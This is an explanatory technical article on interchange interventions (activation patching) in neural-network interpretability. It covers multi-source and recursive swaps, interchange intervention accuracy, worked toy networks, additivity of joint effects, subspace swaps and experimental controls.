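# Multi-source and recursive interchange interventions in neural networks

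## What an interchange intervention is, and its two extensions

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the value that part had on a different input, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts, that is evidence for the explanation. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine and alter a trained network's internals to work out what algorithm it runs.

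*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then the third, or it might start with the last two. It outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3) either way, so the correct answer doesn't show which algorithm it uses. An interchange intervention can test whether a certain group of neurons holds the sum of the first two numbers. We run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the state of those neurons, and paste it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the neurons do hold that sum, the network now computes 4 + 5 + 3 and outputs 12.

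However, the output would also be 12 if the neurons held the sum of the last two numbers, because the altered run would then compute 1 + 5 + 6. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a pair of inputs that distinguishes the two hypotheses. With (1, 3, 5) in place of (1, 2, 3), the first hypothesis predicts 14 and the second predicts 12. A swap can only distinguish hypotheses that predict different outputs for it, so experimenters repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs.

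### Hierarchical equality

A slightly richer task makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. In hierarchical equality the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True when both pairs are equal or both are unequal. With pentagons, squares and triangles as the objects, (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) is True and so is (pentagon, square, triangle, square), while (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) is False. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, the main theoretical reference on these methods, use the task because an obvious algorithm solves it:

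- Y1 records whether the first pair is equal.
- Y2 records whether the second pair is equal.
- Z, the output, records whether Y1 and Y2 have the same value.

Written like this, the algorithm is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each computed from others by a fixed rule. This one has seven variables, including the four input shapes. Intervening on a causal model means replacing one variable's rule with a constant and recomputing everything downstream. For example, with the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), we can force Y1 to False. The shapes stay the same, but Y1 and Y2 are now both False, so Z becomes True.

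A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as its variables and weighted sums as its rules. It can be compared with a short, readable algorithm because the same intervention makes sense in both. The algorithm is the high-level model, and the hypothesis being tested is that the network implements it.

### Sites and alignments

Geiger and colleagues built a small network for this task and set its weights by hand. Each of the four shapes is represented by two numbers (0.012 and −0.301 for a pentagon), so the input layer has eight neurons. The first hidden layer also has eight neurons, of which four receive input only from the first pair of shapes and four only from the second pair. A second hidden layer combines their outputs. The network has two output neurons, and its answer is True when the first has the larger value and False otherwise.

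A site is the part of a network that the hypothesis matches to one high-level variable. In the hand-built network, the first four neurons of the first hidden layer are the site for Y1 and the last four are the site for Y2. In a large language model, a site might be the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) or a subspace, meaning a few directions in a layer's activity rather than a list of neurons.

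An alignment is the full matching of variables to sites, together with a rule for translating a site's state into a high-level value. Researchers stipulate the rule for inputs and outputs. For the sites in between, they derive it by running the network on an input and assigning the resulting state of the Y2 site, for example, the value that the algorithm gives Y2 on that input. Different states can have the same value. A triangle next to a square produces different numbers in the four neurons than a square next to a pentagon does, but both mean False. However, if two inputs produced the same state at the site while the algorithm gave Y2 different values on them, no consistent rule would exist and the alignment would be wrong.

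Under this rule, a state that no input produces has no interpretation, so the high-level model makes no prediction about it. This is one reason to take values from real runs instead of inventing them.

Interchange interventions don't determine which parts of a network to intervene on. In a trained network, the alignment is a guess, and according to the Stanford AI Lab post, the number of possible alignments is astronomically large.

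### One swap, worked by hand

The experimenter runs the network on a base input and overwrites some of the network's sites during that run. A source input is one the experimenter runs the network on only to supply a value for a site. The simplest interchange intervention, a single-source swap, overwrites one site with the value it takes on one source input.

In Geiger and colleagues' example, the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), and the swap targets the algorithm's variable Y2.

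| Run of the algorithm | Y1 | Y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True | False | False |
| Source | False | True | False |
| Base, with Y2 from the source | True | True | True |

The True in the bottom right corner is the counterfactual label, which is the output the high-level model gives under the intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network will give the same output. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on the source and saves the values of the four Y2 neurons. Then they run it on the base, overwrite those four neurons with the saved values, and compute the second hidden layer and the outputs as usual. The network passes if it outputs True.

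This swap is well chosen because the base and the source both give False when left alone, so the network can't pass by repeating either answer. If the supposed Y2 site held the final answer instead, the swap would carry over the source's False, and the network would fail the test, as it should.

### Scoring many swaps

Few trained networks pass every intervention, so they are usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interventions on which the network's output equals the counterfactual label. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed IIA in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) and illustrated it with a network small enough to check by hand.

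That network computes the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 1 for True and 0 for False. It has two hidden neurons, and the hypothesis is that each carries one input, but both neurons mix the two. The first holds 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second holds 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network answers True when the two neurons add up to more than 1. It is correct on all ordinary inputs, because (True, True) gives 1.05 and the other three give at most 0.55.

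If the base is (False, True) and the source is (True, False), swapping the first neuron gives it the source's value of 0.45. The second neuron keeps its base value of 0.5, so the total is 0.95 and the network outputs False. The algorithm outputs True under the same swap because it has a True from each run. The outputs differ because each neuron also depends slightly on the other input, and the network needs those small contributions to reach its threshold. Ordinary inputs don't reveal this because none of them produces 0.45 in one neuron and 0.5 in the other.

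Swapping each of two neurons across 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests. The network fails six of them, so its IIA is 81.25%, while its ordinary accuracy is 100%. A single training step on a swapped run raised IIA to 100%.

The score depends on which swaps it includes. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy. The 2025 definition therefore includes a probability distribution over interventions, and an IIA figure reported without one is hard to interpret.

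### Several sources, and altered sources

Everything so far changes one site with a value from one untouched run. The two extensions each drop one of those restrictions.

A multi-source swap overwrites several sites at once, replacing each site's value with the one it takes on its own source input. In this example, the base is still (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) from the table, and Y2 still comes from (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), which makes it True. Y1 comes from a second source, (triangle, square, pentagon, pentagon), which makes it False. Y1 and Y2 differ, so the counterfactual label is False. With either swap alone, the label would be True.

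The base gives False with or without the joint intervention, because on this task flipping both Y1 and Y2 always leaves Z unchanged. A network on which the swaps had no effect would therefore pass this joint test, and we could detect the problem only with the single swaps.

In the hand-built network, swapping both sites together replaces the whole first hidden layer, so no information from the base input reaches the output. In larger networks, the sites usually make up only a fraction of the network's state. The rest is called the leftover state. The alignment matches it to no high-level variable, and it still carries information from the base input during a swap.

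A recursive, or nested, interchange intervention takes its value from a source run that the experimenter has already intervened on. For example, the altered run in the last row of the table, where Z is True, can serve as the source for a new base, (square, square, pentagon, triangle), whose own label is False. Copying Z from the altered run into the run on the new base changes the label to True. None of the three inputs produces True by itself, so the new label must have come through the altered run.

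The corresponding intervention on the network copies the second hidden layer from the altered run into the new one. In a network this small, the result is known in advance because the output neurons depend only on that layer. The example still shows that nesting requires the copied value to be downstream of the change. Y1 does not depend on Y2, so its value in the altered run is the same as it would be without the change. In a large network, where one component can influence a later one by many routes, nesting lets an experimenter follow the influence along a single route, as in path patching.

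### Names and origins

Much of the literature calls the basic operation activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for it. *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for such experiments, also treats "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as equivalent. Other work uses "activation patching" more broadly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) applies it to substitutions at any scale, from single neurons to whole layers, and some authors include setting activations to zero. Geiger et al. (2025) suggest using "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors and keeping "interchange intervention" for fixing variables to the values they would have on other inputs.

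Patching and interchange interventions differ in how they are typically used as well as in name. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a typical patching experiment in which the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the prompt to be altered (there called the target, here the base) is "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter looks for a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The expected output is the source's own answer, so a shift to "Paris" doesn't show whether the patched site holds the landmark or already holds the city. An explicit high-level model makes it easier to find swaps that would distinguish the two, like the one in the table.

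The term "interchange intervention" goes back to Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words that differ across the sentences (every elm is a tree, for instance), and reversed that relation if the sentence contained "not". They picked the most promising of 36 candidate locations in BERT and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples in a set of 2,678. BERT's behaviour matched the algorithm perfectly only within certain subsets of the examples. The largest subset had 98 examples, which is far more than chance would produce but a small part of the data.

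That study acknowledged that its method had no formal grounding yet. The 2021 paper with the addition example grounded it in the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. The intermediate variables in the paper's addition algorithm are the sum of the first two numbers and a copy of the third. The paper tests each variable with its own single-source swaps and holds that, once both pass, there are no other interventions on the algorithm left to test.

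Two years later, three of the same researchers took a different view in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023). They wrote that a single source input restricts the analysis to high-level models with one intermediate variable, and they redefined the interchange intervention to allow any number of sources. That paper grew into the 2025 journal article, which defines both the multi-source and the recursive forms.

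## When changing one variable at a time is not enough

The 2021 paper uses only single-source swaps, with good reason. If an algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y1 and Y2, a swap on Y1 combines the source's Y1 with the base's Y2. We can therefore give the algorithm any pair of values by choosing the two inputs, and a second source adds no new pairs.

During a swap on Y1, the site for Y2 and the leftover state both keep their base values, and the leftover state usually contains enough of the base input to work out Y2 again. In a language model, for example, every word of the base prompt is still there. If the output is correct, we can't tell whether the network took Y2 from its site or from the leftover state. Swapping Y2 separately shows that its site matters, but in those runs the leftover state still agrees with the Y1 site. No single-source run shows the network using both sites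 at once without support from the base input.

Geiger and colleagues allow for this in the 2022 paper that introduced IIA. Their definition covers one variable at a time and marginalises the others, removing them from the algorithm and connecting their inputs directly to whatever used them. Passing the swaps on Y1 therefore supports an algorithm with Y1 as its only intermediate variable, and likewise for Y2. Together, the two results don't establish the algorithm that has both variables.

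### An AND network with a leftover copy

A small constructed example shows how the two results can hold while the full algorithm fails. The algorithm is Z = Y1 AND Y2, where Y1 and Y2 copy two True/False inputs. In the network, site A holds the value of Y1, site B holds the value of Y2, and a leftover site, C, holds a copy of both inputs.

The network outputs A AND B if at least one of A and B matches its copy in C. If neither matches, it outputs the AND of the two copies.

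On an ordinary input, A and B both agree with C, so the answer is correct. A single-source swap changes only one site, and the other still agrees with C, so the network outputs A AND B, the counterfactual label. The network passes all 32 possible single-source swaps, so its IIA is 100%.

A two-source swap can make both sites disagree with C. The table gives the network's output for every base input and every pair of values the sources can supply.

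| Base input (copied in C) | A False, B False | A False, B True | A True, B False | A True, B True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, False | False | False | False | False (label: True) |
| False, True | False | False | False | True |
| True, False | False | False | False | True |
| True, True | True (label: False) | False | False | True |

If we draw the base and both sources uniformly at random, the 16 cells are equally likely. The network fails in two of them, so its IIA on two-source swaps is 14/16, or 87.5%.

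Both values differ from the base in only four cells, on the diagonal from the top right to the bottom left. Single-source swaps never reach these cells, and the network fails in half of them. It passes in the other two only because the label there is False, which C also gives. If an experimenter keeps only the joint swaps that change both values and the correct answer, the network fails every time. By contrast, pooling the 32 single-source swaps with the 64 possible two-source swaps gives an IIA of 91.7%, which makes the failure look minor.

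Without C, joint swaps on two variables would be redundant. They are redundant in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, because its two sites make up the whole first hidden layer. If Y1 comes from one source and Y2 from another, the layer is the same as in a single-source swap on Y1 with the second source as its base. Geiger and colleagues verified that network on both kinds of swap. With 81 possible inputs there are 531,441 double-source interventions, but each gives the same output as one of the 6,561 single-source swaps on Y1.

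Changing one variable at a time can also make a component look irrelevant when it isn't. Suppose a network outputs True if either of two copies of a value is True. When both are True, changing either copy alone has no effect, but changing both flips the output. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that methods that test components individually systematically miss such causes, and that this kind of redundancy is very common in neural networks.

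Formal definitions of abstraction let researchers choose the interventions under which two models must correspond. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) defines a strong version that requires correspondence under all high-level interventions, including joint ones, and a weaker version that requires it only for a chosen set. A smaller set makes the connection between the models weaker, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out. If the set contains only the empty intervention, which changes nothing, a mapping with no causal meaning can satisfy the definition. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) includes joint swaps in its basic definition of interchange interventions, which allows any number of non-overlapping sites, each with its own source. A researcher who runs only single-source swaps is therefore testing a claim that is legitimate but weaker than "the network implements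 this algorithm".

### Three variables, and variables in a chain

Single-source swaps can also miss combinations of values when three or more variables depend on the same inputs. For example, an algorithm might find the largest of three different numbers using three variables, each recording whether the number in its position is the largest. The output is the sum of the numbers whose variables are True. On (9, 2, 4), only the first variable is True, so the output is 9.

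Every input makes exactly one of the three variables True. If we take the second variable from (1, 8, 3), two are True and the label is 9 + 2 = 11. To make all three True, we also need to take the third variable from another source, such as (5, 0, 7), and the label becomes 15. If a network added two marked numbers correctly but three incorrectly, no single-source swap would reveal the error.

It's debatable whether that should count against the network, since three different numbers can't all be the largest. *Abstracting Causal Models* notes more generally that when high-level variables are not logically independent, some interventions on them are not meaningful. I would probably run the swap if the hypothesis is about how the network adds up marked numbers, and leave it out if it is only about finding the largest.

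Suppose we hypothesize a chain in which Y1 affects Z only through Y2. In the algorithm, Y1 copies a True/False input, Y2 copies Y1, and Z copies Y2. In the network, site A holds Y1, site B copies A, and the leftover site C also holds a copy of the input. The network outputs C's value if A and B both match it, and the opposite value otherwise.

This network also passes every single-source swap. Giving A the opposite value changes B too and flips the output, as it should. Giving B the opposite value also correctly flips the output. But the network fails when a joint swap gives A the opposite value and writes the base's own value into B. The algorithm's output follows Y2 and stays the same, whereas the network's output flips because A differs from C. A therefore affects the output by a route that bypasses B. With random inputs, a quarter of the joint swaps fail this way.

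The joint swap here measures a controlled direct effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a variable has such an effect if changing it changes the outcome for at least one setting of the other variables. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) writes the average effect as E{Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)}, where Y is the outcome, 1 and 0 are values of the variable under test, and m is the value at which the experimenter fixes the intermediate variable. Measuring this difference therefore requires setting both variables. If the chain is right, the difference is zero for every m.

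### Why single-variable results don't determine joint ones

These networks are contrived, but the problem is general. Researchers in causal inference have asked whether experiments on one variable at a time can predict the effect of changing several together, since joint experiments on genes or marketing channels are expensive. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf, 2025) proves that they can't without further assumptions. It gives two causal models that agree on observational data and on every single-variable experiment, but disagree when both variables are set together.

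Everything in the two models is True or False. H is a hidden cause, and U and V are chance events. All three are independent and True with probability p. In both models, X1 = H and X2 = X1 AND H AND V. The models differ only in their rule for the outcome:

- Long rule: X1 AND X2 AND H AND U
- Short rule: X2 AND H AND U

With no intervention, X2 is True only when X1 is True, so the long rule's extra condition that X1 be True makes no difference. If we set X1 to False, X2 becomes False and so does the outcome under either rule. If we set X1 to True, the extra condition is met. If we set only X2, X1 still equals H, which both rules already require to be True.

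Setting X1 to False and X2 to True separates the two rules. The long rule always gives False, while the short rule gives True whenever H and U are both True, which has probability p², or 25% if p is one half. No amount of ordinary or single-variable data is enough to predict which result will occur. Saengkyongam and Silva (2020) had already proved this in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions*, using a similar pair of models that needs only one coin flip.

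In a neural network, the base input plays the role of H because it determines both sites and affects the output through the leftover state. The AND network with the leftover copy and a plain network that always outputs A AND B are another such pair. They give the same output on all ordinary inputs and single-source swaps, but differ in two cells of the table.

Kekić and colleagues prove an exception for additive outcomes, which are sums of separate contributions, one from each variable. Each contribution can be any function of its variable and a hidden cause, provided that this hidden cause directly affects only that variable and the outcome. Single-variable experiments and ordinary data are then enough to work out the joint effect.

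The proof compares average outcomes at the same values of X1 and X2. In ordinary data, those values carry information about the hidden causes, which distorts every contribution. Setting X1 by hand removes the distortion from X1's contribution and leaves X2's as it was. The difference between that experiment and the ordinary data is therefore the correction for X1 alone. X2 has its own correction, and because the contributions add up, the corrections do too:

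joint = ordinary + (X1 set − ordinary) + (X2 set − ordinary)

Each further variable adds one more correction. The proof also assumes that the variables cover the same range of values in every experiment. If variables interact within certain groups but the contributions of the groups simply sum, joint experiments within each group are enough.

Saengkyongam and Silva found a different exception. Their variables can combine in any way, but must be continuous and have Gaussian noise added. This condition has no obvious counterpart in a network whose sites are exact functions of the input.

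Even where additivity holds, the indirect method that relies on it can require much more data than direct joint experiments. In simulations by Kekić and colleagues, it needed more than ten times as much to reach similar accuracy. A joint swap in a neural network takes only a few extra runs, so interpretability researchers have less reason than geneticists to avoid joint experiments.

### What additivity would mean inside a network

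The score that determines a network's answer is additive if a joint swap changes it by the sum of the changes that the single swaps make on the same base. In the small AND network from the 2022 paper, the score is the sum of two hidden neurons, and the network answers True when the score is more than 1. On the base (False, False), the score is 0. Copying only the first neuron from (True, True) gives 0.5, copying only the second gives 0.55, and copying both gives 1.05, which is the sum of the two changes. An experimenter who wants to use additivity has to record scores because the answers aren't additive. Each single swap leaves the answer at False, but the joint swap makes it True.

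Some hypotheses rule out additivity. One example is hierarchical equality, with a score that is positive for True and negative for False. If both pairs are equal in the base, the score starts out positive, and making either pair alone unequal should turn it negative. Under additivity, the score after both changes is the sum of the two negative scores minus the positive one, which is negative. But the right answer is True when both pairs are unequal, so a network that gets all of these swaps right can't be additive in those two sites.

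In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components read. The effects of patching several components may not simply add up, though, because later components process that total nonlinearly and the stream also carries information around whichever component the experimenter patches. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of a joint patch equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more patched components.

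A component's interaction with the rest of the network disappears if the later computation responds additively to changes in the component's state and in the state that bypasses it, as it does when it is linear. Otherwise, the interaction is at most the product of how far the component's state moves, how far the bypassing state moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. Very similar base and source inputs therefore tend to hide interactions. Artificial test networks also tend to hide them. In 99 of 129 programs compiled into transformers with a tool called Tracr, the interaction was practically zero throughout.

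In trained networks, the effects of separate patches can be far from additive. Vaidvanathan and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences that it should complete with one of two names, and measured the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Patching in states from another prompt at 26 attention heads known to matter for the task lowered this margin by 4.75. Patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If the effects were additive, patching all 144 heads would lower the margin by 6.19, but it fell by 3.68, less than for the 26 heads alone.

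Adding up single-head effects can also underestimate the joint effect. On the same task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that disabling a group of eleven heads, some of which act as backups for others, had an effect of 1.30, while the single-head effects added up to only 0.67. The effects were roughly additive for a random group of the same size. But additivity is hard to assume for the sites in an alignment, because they are hypothesized to work together.

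In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found a case much closer to additive. They disabled three groups of heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B that lead it to repeat an irrelevant earlier answer, such as "Tokyo" when the question is about the capital of China. A formula that added the groups' effects explained 57.2% of the variation in the results, and including every interaction raised this only to 57.8%. Both formulas leave more than 40% of the variation unexplained, so effects that are nearly additive on average may not be on a particular prompt. This matters for a swap test because it scores each prompt separately.

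### When single swaps are enough

Single-source swaps are enough to test a claim about one variable. They are also enough for two variables if the two sites together carry everything that passes from the input to the output. Sometimes the architecture guarantees this, as in the hand-built network. When it doesn't, a quick check is to copy both sites from the same source. If nothing bypasses them, the output will exactly match the source's output. The AND network fails this check when the base is (False, False) and the source is (True, True). Passing is encouraging but not conclusive, because the state that wasn't copied might still matter when the two sites come from different sources.

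If some information bypasses the sites, single swaps can replace joint swaps only where scores are additive, and checking this requires a sample of joint swaps. If the sampled results differ from the sum of the single effects, or if the algorithm combines its variables non-additively, the test must include joint swaps. These should cover each group of variables that the algorithm combines, and any variable that is supposed to act only through another. For a combination like AND, the most informative joint swaps change every value in the group and also change the correct answer. For a chain, in which one variable acts through another, the joint swap should change the earlier variable and hold the later one fixed.

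## Running a test with several source inputs

A joint swap on k sites takes k + 1 runs of the network, one for each source and one for the base. The steps are:

1. Fix the alignment. In a language model, a site usually includes a word position as well as a layer, and the position can differ from prompt to prompt.
2. Choose a base input and k source inputs, one for each variable in the swap.
3. Run the network on each source and store the state of that source's site. The rest of the run is not needed.
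4. Run the network on the base. When the computation reaches one of the sites, overwrite it with the stored state, and compute everything else as usual.
5. Compute the counterfactual label. Run the algorithm on each source to get the value of that source's variable, then run it on the base with those k values fixed.
6. Compare the network's output with the label.

Repeating steps 2 to 6 for many choices of inputs gives the IIA.

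The score depends on which inputs are allowed in step 2 and on what counts as a match in step 6. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) swap the answers to arithmetic problems inside Gemma4-12B-it, a model that takes both text and images. They use only problems that the model answers correctly. If the model gets a source wrong, the site may already hold the wrong value, which makes a failed swap hard to interpret. The result therefore covers only problems the model can solve. The model writes numbers digit by digit, so the researchers count a swap as successful only if the model generates the whole target number.

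*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule. It studies how models choose between "he", "she" and "they", and compares only the probabilities of these pronouns, because a word like "the" can be more probable than any of them.

### A two-unit network, worked through

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a network small enough to test by hand. It computes the AND of two inputs, x1 and x2, coded as 1 for True and 0 for False. Its only hidden layer has two units, which rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees:

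H1 = 0.940 · x1 − 0.342 · x2

H2 = 0.342 · x1 + 0.940 · x2

The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The output is H1 + H2 − 1.8, and a positive output means True.

| Input | H1 | H2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.20 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.52 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.08 | True |

The algorithm copies its first input to an intermediate variable V1 and its second to another, V2, then outputs V1 AND V2. The obvious alignment maps V1 to H1 and V2 to H2.

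Suppose the base is (0, 0), the source for H1 is (1, 1) and the source for H2 is (0, 1). The stored states are 0.598 for H1 and 0.940 for H2. Inserting both into the base run gives an output of 0.598 + 0.940 − 1.8, or about −0.26, which counts as False. In the algorithm, V1 is True on the first source and V2 is True on the second, so the label is True and the network fails the test.

The next table gives the output for all 16 pairs of sources. The label is True in the four cells where the source for H1 has a 1 in first place and the source for H2 has a 1 in second place.

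| Source for H1 | H2 from (0, 0) | H2 from (0, 1) | H2 from (1, 0) | H2 from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.80 | −0.86 | −1.46 | −0.52 |
| (0, 1) | −2.14 | −1.20 | −1.80 | −0.86 |
| (1, 0) | −0.86 | 0.08 (label: True) | −0.52 | 0.42 (label: True) |
| (1, 1) | −1.20 | −0.26 (label: True) | −0.86 | 0.08 (label: True) |

The network is right in 15 of the 16 cells, an IIA of 93.75%, but a network that always answered False would be right in 12, an IIA of 75%.

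The one failure occurs because each unit depends on both inputs, which also caused the failures in the earlier AND network. The failed swap takes H1 from (1, 1), where the second input has lowered it by 0.342, but takes H2 from (0, 1), where the first input hasn't raised it by the same amount.

As in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the two sites make up the whole hidden layer. The base therefore makes no difference, and single-source swaps give the same score, 15 out of 16 for each unit.

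### The formal definition

The 2025 article by Geiger and colleagues defines the operation for any causal model M, so one formula covers both the algorithm and the network. In slightly simplified notation, its Definition 44 is:

IntInv(M, ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, ⟨X₁, …, Xₖ⟩) = Proj(X₁, Solve(M, s₁)) ∪ … ∪ Proj(Xₖ, Solve(M, sₖ))

Here s₁ to sₖ are the source inputs, and X₁ to Xₖ are the sets of non-input variables to overwrite. Solve(M, s₁) is the list of values that all the variables take when the model runs on s₁, and Proj keeps only the values of the variables in X₁. The union combines the k shortened lists into one list of assignments. The experimenter then runs the model on the base, which doesn't appear in the formula, with these assignments in force.

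The definition requires the sets X₁ to Xₖ to be disjoint, because otherwise the combined list could give one neuron two values. An experimenter could still write to overlapping sites one after the other, but the result would depend on the order, because the source written last would partly overwrite the other source's value. Geiger and colleagues show this with two properties of interventions. If two interventions set different variables, their order doesn't matter, and if they set the same variable, the second erases the first. The algorithm has no counterpart to this overwriting, because V1 and V2 are separate variables.

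Disjoint sites can still affect each other. Suppose an algorithm computes S, the sum of two numbers, and then T, the total after adding a third. In a run on (1, 2, 3), we set S to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), and T to 6, its value on (2, 2, 2). The label is 6, because S affects the output only through T, which we have fixed.

In the network, the site for T lies downstream of the site for S, so writing in the stored state for T erases any effect that swapping S had on T's site. As in the chain example of the previous section, the joint swap therefore tests only whether S affects the output by a route that bypasses T. To test whether S affects T, the experimenter has to either not intervene on T or use a recursive intervention, which takes T's state from a run in which S has already changed.

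### When the sites are subspaces

The two-unit network fails because V1 and V2 don't correspond to separate units. They do correspond to separate directions in the hidden layer, though, and the 2023 paper's Definition 3 extends the joint swap to cover this case. If h(x) is the state of a layer on input x, the state after the swap is:

h* = R⁻¹(P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s₁) + … + Pₖ R h(sₖ))

R is a rotation that expresses the layer's state in new coordinates. These coordinates are split into k + 1 orthogonal parts, and each P keeps one part and sets the others to zero. P₀ keeps the part that comes from the base b, and P₁ to Pₖ keep the parts that come from the k sources. R⁻¹ then rotates the combined state back to the original coordinates, which the rest of the network expects.

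For the two-unit network, the right choice of R is a rotation by −20 degrees, which undoes the one in the weights. The new coordinates, Y1 and Y2, are then exactly the first and second input. The swap that failed now goes like this:

- On the source (1, 1), the units hold 0.598 and 1.282. After rotation these are Y1 = 1 and Y2 = 1, and the swap keeps Y1.
- On the source (0, 1), the units hold −0.342 and 0.940. After rotation these are Y1 = 0 and Y2 = 1, and the swap keeps Y2.
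- The assembled state is (1, 1). Rotating it back gives 0.598 and 1.282, the output is 0.08, and the network answers True, as it should.

In the new coordinates, the output is 1.282 · Y1 + 0.598 · Y2 − 1.8. This is positive only when both coordinates are 1, so all 16 pairs of sources give the right answer. The weights are the same as before, and only the choice of sites has changed.

The raw units fail only because the bias is −1.8. With a bias of −1.4, the failed cell would come out at 0.14 instead of −0.26, and every other answer would stay the same. Both alignments would then score 16 out of 16, even though H1 would still mix the two inputs. A perfect score shows that an alignment predicts the answers, but a different alignment may predict them just as well.

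Here we can read the rotation off the weights. In a trained network, researchers usually have to learn it from examples of swaps.

An equivalent way to write the formula is often easier to program. It starts from the base state and, for each source, adds the difference between source and base within that source's subspace:

h* = h(b) + B₁B₁ᵀ(h(s₁) − h(b)) + … + BₖBₖᵀ(h(sₖ) − h(b))

The columns of each matrix B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Juan and colleagues use this form with one source. Their layer has 3,840 dimensions and the subspace has 22, so they store about 84,000 numbers instead of the 14.7 million in a full rotation matrix.

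Subspaces that take values from different sources must be perpendicular, just as sets of neurons must be disjoint, so that writing one source's value doesn't change another's. If two directions meet at 60 degrees, moving the state by 1 along the second also changes its component along the first by 0.5, so writing the second source's value would alter the first's. Subspaces taken from a single rotation are perpendicular by construction, but those found in separate searches may well overlap. Trinley and colleagues searched separately for three mechanisms behind a model's choice of pronoun. One of the resulting subspaces was for the pronoun the text gave to an occupation, and another was for the pronoun stereotypically associated with it. These two behaved like a single overlapping subspace, so swapping both at once would first require finding a perpendicular pair.

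Trinley and colleagues give the formula with k sources, but each of their interventions uses only one. Because the formula in a methods section can allow more sources than the experiments use, readers judging a study need to check how many its swaps used.

A subspace swap overwrites only part of a layer, so when one site is downstream of another, the result of the later swap can still depend on the earlier one. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) swaps subspaces at several neighbouring layers in one run. At each layer, the formula uses the current base state, including any changes from swaps at earlier layers. The part that the later swap leaves unchanged therefore carries some of the earlier swap's effect. Pasting in base states saved from a clean run would remove that effect and make it a different experiment.

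### Controls

Three controls are worth running alongside any joint test.

If the values at all sites come from the base input itself, the output scores should match those of an ordinary run up to rounding error. If they don't, the code is probably reading or writing the wrong layer or word position.

As a control, the previous section set all sites from the same source input to look for information that bypasses the sites. The success rate of these same-source swaps is also a baseline for the mixed swaps. In the two-unit network with raw units as sites, all four same-source swaps succeed but only 11 of the 12 mixed ones do, so the problem lies in combining states from different inputs. If the same-source swaps often failed too, we could learn little from failures of the mixed swaps about how the variables combine.

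The same control can check the code. Juan and colleagues split their 22-dimensional subspace into parts of 9 and 13 dimensions. Writing both parts from one source must give the same state as an ordinary swap of all 22. But a same-source swap can't reveal that two sites overlap, because the shared part receives the same value twice. To detect an overlap, we can write from two different sources in both orders and check whether the results match. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), a tutorial for the pyvene library, compares the two orders for a pair of subspaces and gets identical results. However, both subspaces take their values from the same source, so the results would have matched even if the subspaces had overlapped.

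**Randomly chosen sites.** These show how much of the score any site of that size would get. The floor is often well above zero. In the two-unit network, with the base and both sources drawn at random, a swap that had no effect would still match the label 62.5% of the time, because most labels and most base answers are False. Juan and colleagues build the comparison into their measure:

recovery = (score of the tested subspace − score of a random one) / (score of the subspace trained for that condition − score of a random one)

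On this scale, a score of 0 is no better than random. Subspaces trained on text and reused on images of the same operation, or trained on images and reused on text, averaged 53.2%.

A random site should resemble the tested site in more than size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removes a subspace instead of swapping it, and as a control it removes a random set of perpendicular directions at the same layers. The paper notes two weaknesses in this control. A random subspace carries much less of the network's activity than one in heavy use, so the comparison can't show whether an effect is specific to the tested subspace or would follow from removing any heavily used one. The paper also drew only one random subspace, which doesn't show how much such subspaces vary.

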